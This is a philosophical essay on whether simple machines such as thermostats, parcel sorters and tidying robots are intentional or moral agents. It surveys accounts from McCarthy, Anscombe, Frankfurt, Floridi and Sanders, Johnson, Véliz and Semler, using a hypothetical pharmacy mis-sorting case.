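McCarthy proposes that a machine's output is a *deliberate action* if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. If a set point is an intention, turning on the heating qualifies, since the thermostat would have left it off at a lower setting. But McCarthy lists intentions separately from goals. He suggests, as one axiom of a theory of intention, that a machine intends an action when it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He does not treat this as a complete definition. He also notes that the philosopher David Armstrong wanted to add an element of feedback, so that somebody who intends to do something is committed to doing it one way or another.

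The thermostat has feedback, but McCarthy doesn't credit it with an opinion even about whether the heating is on, let alone about what it could do instead. His axiom therefore gives us no reason to credit it with intentions. If an intentional agent must have intentions as well as beliefs and desires, we can say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold and acts on its goal without being an intentional agent. The first three claims are then consistent, but only under a stricter definition of intentional agency than List's.

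A fairly simple tidying robot could meet McCarthy's standard. Suppose it lists three routes to a bottle, works out where each leads, and stores "I will take the left one" before it sets off. It then has a record of what it will do and what else it could do. McCarthy similarly defines a machine's action as free if the machine does it because it believes "I should do X now" and wouldn't have done it if it had believed "I shouldn't do X now". He regards this as a technical matter within a theory that ascribes beliefs, and admits that people could still argue about whether to accept the theory.

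### What philosophers of action add

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that some beings seem to be genuine agents even though they cannot act intentionally. The tidying robot may be one of them, but this depends on what intentional action requires.

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe describes a man pumping poisoned water into the supply of a house. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people inside, which she treats as four descriptions of one action. The action is intentional under a description if he could give a reason when asked "Why are you doing that?" If he is also clicking out a rhythm with the pump and says, "I wasn't aware I was doing that", he is not making the rhythm intentionally. Anscombe adds that people normally know what they are doing without observing themselves.

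Pettit makes a related distinction between two senses of "intentionally". In the stronger sense, you do something knowingly and deliberately. If you climb dangerous mountains, foreseeing the risk to your health but not climbing in order to take it, you risk your health intentionally only in the weaker sense.

Suppose the tidying robot rumples a rug on its way to a bottle. Its aim is to reach the bottle, because it would have turned round if the bottle had been somewhere else. Rumpling the rug is a side effect, because the robot would have taken the same route across a bare floor. We can therefore tell the two apart without asking what the robot's owner wanted. But if the robot never predicted what would happen to the rug, it didn't rumple it knowingly, even in Pettit's weaker sense. It could display "fetching the bottle" when somebody asks why it is moving, but it couldn't consider whether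 this was a good reason to move.

For Davidson, somebody acts intentionally if a suitable belief and desire cause the action in the right way. He describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The climber realises that he could loosen his hold, and the thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His belief and desire caused the other man's fall, but the climber didn't drop him intentionally. Something similar could happen to the robot if calculating how to lift a bottle overheated its processor, making the gripper jerk and flick the bottle upright. Ordinarily, though, its record of the bottle and its objective guide the gripper throughout the movement, so it seems to meet Davidson's requirement. He would still have denied that the robot acts intentionally, because he came to think that only creatures with language have beliefs.

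*Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* sets out critics' complaint that causal theories of action reduce the agent to a mere arena in which mental and physical events take place. This seems true of a thermostat, in which a reading and a set point close a switch and the thermostat itself has nothing left to do. But the critics make the same complaint about causal theories of human action. If the complaint is fair, it is a reason to reject those theories, and it doesn't show how to use them to distinguish people from thermostats.

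Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) focuses on what guides a movement while it is happening rather than on what causes it. A driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed may never touch a pedal, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to intervene. When your pupils adjust to the light, a mechanism in your body guides them, rather than you. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy moves them by pulling on strings. Frankfurt therefore doesn't require speech or reflection for action. The thermostat resembles the pupil, since it has only one mechanism. The tidying robot coordinates its camera, wheels and gripper and can correct any of them on the way to the bottle, so it has a much better claim to guide its own movements.

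The tidying robot may fit Bratman's account of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) less well. If I decide to catch the nine o'clock train tomorrow, I stop comparing it with the bus, start working out how to reach the station, and turn down an invitation to breakfast at nine. I could have had the same beliefs and desires without deciding. If two fallen bottles are equally far from the robot, small errors in its camera could make first one and then the other look nearer. A robot that always heads for whichever looks nearer may then turn back and forth and reach neither. If it had a plan, it would settle on one bottle and reconsider only if something important changed.

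Our tidying robot may not have such plans, but engineers could add them. List quotes the AI researcher Miller, who notes that some AI models explicitly use beliefs, desires and intentions. Bratman's requirement therefore excludes many simple machines, but not all machines. By contrast, the robot would need far more than an extra program module to weigh its reasons as Anscombe's man can.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require a kind of deliberation that is easier to specify. An agent must be able to build a model of its world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. In the idealised version, it calculates the expected utility of each action i:

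E_i = Σ_j p_j U_j

Here p_j is the probability that the action leads to outcome j, and U_j is the value of that outcome. Suppose standing a bottle up is worth 10 points to the robot. Driving round the chair succeeds nine times out of ten but uses battery charge worth 3 points. Pushing the chair aside succeeds six times out of ten and uses charge worth only 1 point. The expected utilities are 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the robot should drive round.

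Adlam and colleagues contrast this with Russell and Norvig's much broader use of "agent", which includes a thermostat as a *simple reflex agent*. They also argue that a machine that looked up the best action in a table, instead of predicting anything, would need an impossibly large table in a complex environment. The sorter needs a table with only two rows, so its engineers had no reason to give it a model of anything. This sensibly explains why simple machines don't deliberate. But Adlam and colleagues allow that other fields may need other concepts of agency, so they haven't shown that a system must deliberate in order to act at all.

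### Is a goal or a rule the better explanation?

A falling stone follows a curve. If we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it doesn't fall in a straight line, so Newton's laws give us a better explanation. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn comparisons of this kind into a calculation. They describe a system as a *device* if they use a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and as an *agent* if they use a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. An observer who starts with no preference between the two can then apply Bayes' rule:

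P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over many possible rules.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, it has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. As a device, it responds only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so the better explanation has the lower number:

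| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
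| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, but only just |

For the path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The inefficient path to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because the balloon is so hard to reach that something following a simple rule would be unlikely to get there.

The results depend on which explanations Orseau and colleagues allow. When they didn't let the agent change its goal, the path towards two balloons scored 92.14 under the agent explanation, and the device explanation won. Neither explanation fits the random path well, but the calculation still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, since there is no third option. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small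 grid worlds.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if the temperature is too low, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Similarly, we could say that the sorter pushes every parcel over 5 kg, or that it uses its reading to try to get heavy parcels into lane B. Both descriptions predict the same movement for every parcel, so observing even a million parcels wouldn't favour either. By contrast, they think there is a strong case for describing the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves in terms of goals, even when it doesn't look ahead, because describing its mechanism takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

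### Swapping the sorter's lanes

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this approach. First, when a system makes only one binary choice, its behaviour is so easy to describe that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description. This applies to the sorter, which either pushes or doesn't. Second, the calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, but it isn't trying to do so.

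Kenton and colleagues instead propose testing for agency by asking whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes with what it does. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that knew its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably charge a different price.

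Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise it is in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. We can change either probability, let the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and see what it does:

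| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The cheese is usually on the left (0.9) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The mouse usually slips the opposite way (0.75) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In both altered situations, a mouse that wants cheese should switch to choosing left. We can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this kind correctly identify which variables are a system's decisions and which are its goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change.

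Suppose workers rearrange the belts so that the arm pushes parcels into lane A, and the parcels it leaves alone roll into lane B. The fixed-rule sorter still pushes a 6 kg parcel into lane A and lets a 4 kg parcel roll into lane B, so both end up in the wrong lane. It will make the same mistakes with the next thousand parcels, so it isn't an agent by this test. An employee doing the job by hand would start pushing the light parcels instead as soon as somebody told her about the change. The comparison is fair even though nobody can tell the sorter anything, because its inability to take in information about what its arm achieves is part of what the test shows.

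The thermostat also fails to adapt its policy when its actions have different effects. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room, and the thermostat would keep following its old rule. The thermostat changes its behaviour when somebody opens a window, by running the heating for longer, but its policy stays the same.

The results change if we include the process that created the machine. Engineers who knew about the rearranged belts would have written the opposite rule, and designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat. So Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, and the same reasoning applies to the sorter. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

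This clarifies the common remark that the sorter's goal is really its designers' goal, because the designers are the part of the larger system that would adapt. But we learn very little from it about the sorter itself. If a plumber chose the rock because it fitted the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would also adapt to a wider pipe, and nobody would conclude that the rock had gained agency.

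The trained sorter can't adapt to the new belts on its own either, because its engineers have frozen its parameters. Retraining it wouldn't necessarily help. If staff still labelled heavy parcels "B" and the output "B" still moved the arm the same way, the new classifier would repeat the old one's mistakes, because its training didn't depend on where parcels end up. Someone would have to notice the problem and change the labels or the wiring. If the engineers instead trained a sorter by rewarding it for each parcel that reached the correct lane, the training process would adapt to the new belts. Kenton and colleagues say that such a training process is an agent but that the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

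This seems too strict as an account of acting on purpose. An experienced chess player who lost the ability to learn anything new could still finish her game intentionally. Butlin also thinks that a system trained with rewards remains an agent after its learning stops. The two accounts can disagree in the other direction too. Suppose a tidying robot plans with a model of how its wheels move it, and somebody enters the information that its left and right wheels have been swapped. The robot could work out new movements at once, so it would pass Kenton's test even if it had never learned anything, which would disqualify it on Butlin's account.

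### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The sorter fails on its own and passes with its designers, so the result depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is true of agency in general. Under the definition it examines, a system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal. We could draw a thermostat's boundary and describe its goal in several ways, and different choices can lead to different answers about whether it is an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to measure it only show how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which develops Dennett's idea mathematically, likewise holds that we can generally interpret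 the same system as an agent in many ways.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. But a result can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A parcel has one speed relative to the belt and another relative to the floor, and anyone can measure either. Similarly, once we decide to consider the sorter without its engineers, it is a fact that the sorter doesn't adapt to the swapped lanes.

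Kagan and colleagues look at how a system processes information, because they think that behaviour alone can mislead us. They distinguish three classes:

- **Class I** systems react to their inputs and have no memory. We could in principle work out the input from the output, apart from random noise.
- **Class II** systems can transform information in ways that we can't reverse, and can remember earlier inputs, but their rules stay the same.
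- **Class III** systems change their own rules as a result of their earlier activity.

They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. Class II fits their definitions better. If all we know is that the heating is on, we can't tell whether the room is at 17 °C or at 12 °C. A thermostat that leaves the heating as it was between 19 °C and 21 °C must also store whether it was on. In either class, the thermostat isn't an agent. Neither is the fixed-rule sorter, nor the trained sorter, whose rules stopped changing when its training ended. The tidying robot could qualify only if its experience still changed how it responded to what it saw.

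Other recent definitions come from people who build AI systems. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a lasting effect on its environment, adapt its goals to circumstances, pursue them by planning several steps, and keep a representation of the environment between interactions. A thermostat affects the room, but it has a fixed target and doesn't plan. It is doubtful that a tidying robot's fixed list of things to tidy counts as an adaptive goal, but a robot with a map may meet the other three requirements.

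Ferreira classifies the thermostat as a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent. It carries out a task for somebody but never has to judge whether a decision is needed or when to make one. It switches whenever the temperature crosses the threshold. Ferreira gives it partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. The test assesses whether a system keeps a stable goal, predicts the consequences of its actions, takes initiative, maintains its goals over time, and reasons consistently. On the scale for goals, level 0 is for systems that merely react and have no representation of a goal. A thermostat is hard to place on this scale because it merely reacts, but its set point is arguably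 a representation of a goal, which it keeps until someone changes the setting. It clearly lacks foresight, because it never predicts what the heating will do.

Most of these tests exclude the thermostat, but their agreement is weaker evidence against its agency than it seems. Kagan and colleagues, for example, argue that definitions based on behaviour are too broad because most people wouldn't want to call a thermostat a true agent. If people choose a test partly because it excludes thermostats, that exclusion is little evidence that thermostats aren't agents. The tidying robot is a more useful case. If it plans its routes with a model it can update, but never changes its method of planning, it can deliberate in the way that Adlam and colleagues require and adapt to swapped wheels. It could also belong to Class III, but only if updating a model counts as changing a rule.

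## Whether a machine without intentions can be a moral agent

A tidying robot may act on beliefs to reach a goal, but hardly anybody thinks it can do wrong. Most people would also say that a fixed-rule sorter cannot do wrong, and philosophers often explain this by saying that only intentional agents can be moral agents. Some philosophers disagree because they think a mindless machine can still be a source of good or evil.

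A hypothetical mail-order pharmacy uses a fixed-rule sorter for its boxes of tablets. An engineer programmed it to check only the first three digits of each box's four-digit code and, if they are 417, to push the box into the lane for blood-pressure tablets. This works for years because the pharmacy stocks only one drug whose code begins with 417. Then the pharmacy adds a diabetes drug with the code 4178. The sorter pushes a box of this drug into the blood-pressure lane, and a packing machine posts it to a patient who isn't diabetic. She takes the tablets, and her blood sugar falls so low that she collapses.

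### Good and evil without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that a moral agent doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility. They begin with the *level of abstraction*, their term for the set of features that someone chooses to observe. Someone buying a used car may ask how many owners it has had, while a mechanic asks whether the engine is original. Both can describe the car correctly without mentioning any of the same features.

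If we observe only whether a thing affects its surroundings, even an earthquake counts as an agent. Floridi and Sanders therefore set three conditions, which a thing has to meet at the level of abstraction we have chosen:

- **Interactivity:** the thing and its surroundings can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus from outside.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes.

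Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. To support this, they imagine that we watch two agents in a hospital through a security camera. Both take in information about a patient, make flexible decisions and revise their methods after earlier successes and failures. One kills the patient and the other cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine, but we can't tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders think we should therefore call both of them moral agents.

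They don't think we first need to find out whether the killer meant to do it. They argue that we can't observe another agent's intentions directly, and that intentions matter only later, when we ask whether the agent is responsible. They add that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could regard human beings as sources of good and harm even if those humans were mindless zombies.

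Floridi and Sanders define good and evil agents by a threshold. To set it, we choose a function of what we observe and a tolerance that the function's value must not exceed. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. For a program that filters email, the function might be the percentage of messages it misfiles.

Suppose a pharmacy has a machine that meets the three conditions, and the pharmacy sets a tolerance of one misdirected box in 10,000. If the machine handles 50,000 boxes in a month and misdirects 20, its error rate is 4 in 10,000, so it is evil. If it misdirects only 3, the rate is 0.6 in 10,000 and it is good, even though three patients have received the wrong drug. The pharmacy could avoid this odd result with a different function, such as one that gives more weight to serious harm. But Floridi and Sanders agree that people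 have to decide how much harm is acceptable, so a machine can be "good" by meeting a standard it has no information about.

### A rule that never changes

The pharmacy's fixed-rule sorter is neither good nor evil by this definition, because it isn't an agent. It is interactive, since boxes affect its reader and its arm affects boxes. It isn't autonomous, because it changes state only when a box arrives, though a timer that put it on standby at night would make it autonomous. The main obstacle is that it isn't adaptable, since it will send the thousandth box with the code 4178 to the same lane as the first, no matter what has happened to patients in the meantime.

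Floridi and Sanders similarly conclude that a hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being as well as the temperature is not an agent. It is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptive, and it would become an agent only if it could regulate the criteria by which it operates. Philosophers who think moral agency doesn't require a mind can therefore accept that simple machines are not moral agents, but they can't give the machines' lack of intentions as the reason.

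Whether a more complicated machine is adaptive depends on the level of abstraction. In 1961 the computer scientist Donald Michie described Menace, a set of about 300 matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box represents a board position and contains coloured beads that represent possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random to choose the next move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads that led to the defeat. If it draws or wins, the operator adds more beads of the same colours as those picked.

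Somebody who watches Menace play a single game can't see it adapt. Over many games, it loses less and less often, so it seems to change its rules and qualifies as an agent. But if we open the matchboxes and read the instructions, we find that the rule for adding and removing beads never changes. Floridi and Sanders say that Menace isn't adaptive at this level, and so isn't an agent. They think a level at which we can't see the code is appropriate for most modern software, because users usually can't see it.

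This makes agency depend too much on what people keep secret. If a company published the code of a program that learns, the program would no longer be an agent to anyone who read the code, although it would still do exactly what it did before. Similarly, if the pharmacy's engineer corrected the rule after a complaint, the sorter would seem to have learned from its mistake to an observer who saw only the boxes, the lanes and the complaints. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels suit a given purpose better than others. But if we want to find out who should answer for the patient's collapse, the most useful level is surely one that includes the code and the engineer.

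### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders say that an agent is *accountable* for any moral good or evil it is the source of, but *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so he was accountable for what he did but not responsible. A rescue dog that finds a missing child is the source of something good, even if the search is only a game to the dog. Floridi and Sanders don't propose to blame machines. When a program causes harm, we can repair, disconnect or delete it without punishing it.

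Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that we can't separate the two ideas in this way. Being accountable normally means that others can demand an answer from us and blame us if we have ignored their interests. If an algorithm wrongs us, we don't think to ask it for compensation, and we go to the people who designed it or were supposed to supervise it. On Véliz's view, if we can identify someone as a moral agent, we can also hold them responsible.

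The examples of Oedipus and the dog show that we can trace good or harm to something without praising or blaming it. But we can also trace harm to the pharmacy's fixed-rule sorter, which needs repair just as urgently as a machine that learns. If calling something "accountable" only means that we should look for the fault there, the word should apply to the sorter too. If it means more than that, Floridi and Sanders need to explain how the ability to change its own rules can make a machine answerable to anybody.

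### Johnson on intending to act

Deborah Johnson argues that a machine can have moral importance without being a moral agent. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, takes from traditional theories of action five conditions for behaviour that we can judge morally:

1. There is an agent with mental states such as beliefs and desires, one of which is an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, for example by moving its body.
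3. The agent's internal states cause this and direct it at some state of the world.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on somebody or something that can be helped or harmed.

She thinks computers can plausibly meet the last four conditions. The pharmacy's sorter seems to meet them too. Its arm moves, a reading inside it causes the movement, the box ends up in a different lane, and a patient suffers. But the sorter fails the first condition because it has no intention to act.

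To show why intentions matter, Johnson describes two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both have a gun within reach. Only John shoots her. The difference is that he forms an intention to shoot, which Johnson says comes from John's freedom. Two of the pharmacy's sorters could not differ in this way. If they have the same rule and the same reading, both will push the box unless one of them is broken.

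Johnson considers the reply that some computers, especially those that learn, are not deterministic and so might be free. She answers that we can't know whether they are free in the way that people are, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. This is a good reason not to assume that such machines are moral agents, but it doesn't support her stronger conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents. If we can't tell whether a machine's freedom is like ours, we can't be certain that it isn't. Her argument is therefore more convincing for simple machines, which we have no reason to suspect of having any freedom.

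Johnson also doesn't want us to treat machines like natural objects. Suppose a child steps on a landmine many years after a war and dies. Nobody meant to kill this child, and nobody else did anything at the moment of the explosion. But designers made the landmine to explode when stepped on, and soldiers put it in that field. Johnson calls such artefacts "moral entities". She thinks that when they cause harm, we should look at the designer, the user and the artefact together, because each contributes to what happens.

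This describes the pharmacy well. The engineer's decision to check only three digits continues to affect patients, even if she has left the company. We can call the rule dangerous without supposing that the sorter did wrong by following it.

### Consciousness and the ability to question an aim

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma counts dogs as agents, since they do things intentionally, but not as moral agents. In his account, a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. For example, someone who accepts that it is wrong to hurt people without good reason must also be able to see that setting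 a person on fire would break this rule.

Himma thinks these capacities presuppose consciousness. He connects moral agency with accountability and argues that it makes no sense to praise or punish something that can't feel pride or shame. This explains why we don't blame the pharmacy's sorter. But his conclusion about moral agency depends on the assumption that only something we can sensibly praise or punish can do right or wrong. Floridi and Sanders would reject that assumption, since they agree that blaming machines is pointless but still think some machines can be moral agents.

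Véliz argues that machines can't question their aims or give them up for moral reasons. For example, some American colleges charge high fees for degrees that are worth little to employers. Algorithms find customers for these colleges by looking for people in poor neighbourhoods who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithms can't ask whether it is right to take advantage of such people, and they can't resign and look for more ethical work. A killer robot also can't become a pacifist after thinking about what it has done. To change an algorithm's aim, we have to reprogram it, because we can't persuade it with reasons as we can a person.

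Our sorter lacks this ability. If the pharmacy sent it a photograph of the patient in hospital, it would keep sending out tablets unless somebody had written a rule about photographs. Even with such a rule, it would stop because the photograph matched a pattern, not because it had reconsidered whether to continue.

Véliz goes further and argues that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She imagines a moral zombie, a creature that behaves exactly as we do but feels nothing. If a woman tells the zombie that it is standing on her foot and that this hurts, it will step back. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. In her view, a being that feels nothing can't value anything, and its "values" can only be items on a list with numbers attached.

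Her claim about aims is much easier to accept than her claim about sentience. We don't need to know anything about feelings to see that the sorter doesn't question its rule. To show that no unfeeling machine could question its aims, Véliz has to say that the zombie only appears to question them, although it behaves exactly like somebody who does. This may be true, but it depends on her view, taken from David Hume, that we need feelings to be moved by moral reasons. She supports this view with the example of psychopaths, who can be intelligent and report what other people think is wrong, but who seem to lack guilt and sympathy. Psychopaths feel some pleasure and pain, so they are at best evidence that moral emotions matter. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary for such emotions but not sufficient.

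### The facts about a box and what ought to happen to it

We can say more exactly what the sorter lacks without deciding whether moral agents must be conscious. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible, which build on his work with Philip Pettit:

- **Moral agency:** it is an intentional agent that can make judgements about what it ought to do and let these judgements guide it.
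- **Relevant information:** it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or can reasonably get it.
- **Free choice:** it has the freedom and control that its choices require.

List accepts that we can interpret even a thermostat as an intentional agent, so he can deny that machines are moral agents without denying that they are intentional agents. He makes the same point about animals that pursue goals but can't judge what is right or wrong.

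Suppose we grant that the pharmacy's sorting machine believes, falsely, that the box on the belt contains blood-pressure tablets. This factual belief differs from a judgement that the box ought to go to a certain patient, since people can agree about all the facts and still disagree about what to do. For example, a pharmacist and a poisoner may both believe that the tablets would make the patient collapse, but the pharmacist concludes that she mustn't send them, while the poisoner sends them.

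A goal isn't a moral judgement. A thief may want a watch and try to get it while believing that she ought to leave it alone. A thermostat's set point of 20 °C makes it heat the room, but the set point isn't an opinion that the room ought to be that warm. Even if we follow McCarthy and express the goal as a belief that "it would be good if" the room were at that temperature, the thermostat has no view about whether its goal is worth pursuing.

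The engineer could add a screen to the sorter that shows the word "WRONG" when a box doesn't match the patient's prescription. This would be useful, but the word would mean only that two codes differ. If the poisoner had written the prescription, the screen would show "WRONG" whenever somebody tried to send the patient a harmless drug.

For the same reason, a machine can follow a moral rule without acting for a moral reason. Suppose the engineer adds the rule "never send penicillin to a patient whose record shows an allergy". The sorter now does what a good pharmacist would do. Véliz quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that a person deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Holding back the penicillin is right because the drug could kill the patient, but the sorter holds it back because a certain field of the record contains a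 mark.

If the mark is missing but a doctor has written elsewhere in the record that the patient nearly died after taking penicillin last year, a pharmacist who reads the note will stop the box, but the sorter will send it. The engineer could add rules for doctors' notes and relatives' telephone warnings, but each rule would cover only the cases she had thought of. Similarly, Véliz points out that a machine with a rule against making people cry would need an exception for vaccinating children. She believes that no set of rules can capture everything morality requires.

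Pharmacists don't think about death every time they check for allergies, and they probably follow the rule mostly out of habit. But they can still notice that something is wrong and recall what the rule is for. This also explains why we might blame a pharmacist for the same false belief that we find in the sorter. If she mistook a box of diabetes tablets for blood-pressure tablets because she hadn't looked at the label, she could have realised that she ought to look, whereas the sorter couldn't have realised that it ought to check the fourth digit.

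The tidying robot is a better candidate for intentional agency than the sorter, but not for moral agency. Suppose it works on a hospital ward, finds a bottle of medicine on the floor and puts it on the nearest bedside table, which belongs to the wrong patient. Even if the robot is an intentional agent, it has no opinion about whether it ought to put medicine within that patient's reach. If this is right, we can deny that such a robot is a moral agent without denying that it is an intentional agent.

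### Could a machine have moral reasons without being conscious?

Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, agrees with Johnson that a moral agent must have intentional states that cause its actions, but he thinks computers could have them. He defines a moral agent as something that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a being whose treatment matters morally. He imagines a computer that contains the representations "Jones is at these coordinates" and "Jones is to be killed". He thinks we would be tempted to call the whole computer a moral agent if these states caused it to kill Jones in the normal running of its program, but not if a power surge set off the weapon.

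One objection is that a computer's reasons belong to its programmers. Powers replies by comparing the computer to a child, whose genes and upbringing also come from others but who eventually acts for reasons of her own. Some philosophers respond that being designed is too much like being manipulated. Powers also denies that having reasons requires consciousness, because a book can contain statements about things without being conscious. This example doesn't help him much, because a book has only derived meaning, and Powers himself says that a moral agent needs internal intentional states.

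His definition also seems too broad on its own. A cat that scratches a baby because it wants to be left in peace acts for its own reasons and causes harm, but it isn't a moral agent. However, Powers also expects that computers with moral agency will be able to recognise other beings as separate from themselves and value them. The pharmacy's sorter can't meet this standard, because it only reads three digits on a box and has no representation of the patient.

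Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, doubts that we should require any particular inner states for moral agency. We treat other people as moral agents even though we can't directly check whether they have such states (the problem of other minds). He therefore proposes to judge whether a system is a moral agent by how it functions. He thinks there may one day be situations in which a machine is responsible and no human is, even if there is no way to punish the machine.

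The problem of other minds is a reason to be careful with a machine that behaves very much as we do. It doesn't show that inner states are irrelevant, because something can matter even if it is hard to detect. The problem is also much smaller for the sorter. We have to infer other people's inner states from their behaviour, but the engineer can read the sorter's whole rule in a few seconds. Even if we judge the sorter only by how it functions, we find nothing that responds to a patient's interests.

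Jen Semler accepts much of what Powers and Tollon say about consciousness but draws a more cautious conclusion about machines. Her *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness and that AI systems could in principle be moral agents. MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, a summary of her article on the same subject, lists the four capacities she considers central: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. She thinks something could have all four without being conscious.

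Semler then asks whether the large language models and reinforcement-learning systems of the time had these capacities. She concludes that they couldn't act intentionally because they had no mental states, whether we define such states by how well they help us interpret a system or by its internal representations. She also finds that they had only minimal moral competence. Not everybody will accept this verdict on advanced systems, but it shows that one can drop the consciousness requirement without counting every machine as a moral agent. The fixed-rule sorter has none of the four capacities, except perhaps action on the most generous definition.

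Semler also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. The actions of a *deontic* moral agent can be morally wrong, while a *responsible* moral agent can also deserve blame for them. This resembles Floridi and Sanders's distinction between accountability and responsibility, but it is more demanding, since in Semler's sense only something that can act intentionally can act wrongly. Semler could therefore say that the sorter caused something bad to happen to the patient, but not that it wronged the patient.

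Semler also argues that it is wrong to hand over moral decisions to AI systems, even if their results are reliable, because this replaces actions with mere behaviour. The objection hardly applies to a machine that puts boxes into lanes, since reading a code is hardly a moral decision. It is more plausible when the pharmacy has one box left and two patients need it, because a rule that gives the box to whoever ordered first would decide between them without anyone considering who needs it more.

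### Who answers for the wrong drug?

If the sorter isn't responsible, responsibility may lie with the people around it, depending on what they knew and did. If the engineer knew that the codes had four digits and checked only three to save time, she was careless. But if she wrote in the manual that no two drugs may share their first three digits, and the manager who ordered the diabetes drug didn't read it, most of the blame shifts to him. If the supplier promised never to reuse those digits and then did so without telling anyone, the supplier may be at fault.

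It may also be hard to find any one person who did something seriously wrong. Suppose the pharmacy told the engineer that three digits were enough, the manager reasonably assumed that the machine read the whole code, and nobody had the job of checking new products against the rule. List discusses a real case, the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, in which almost 200 people died. An inquiry found very poor safety standards at every level of the company that ran the ferry, yet no individual bore a degree of legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm.

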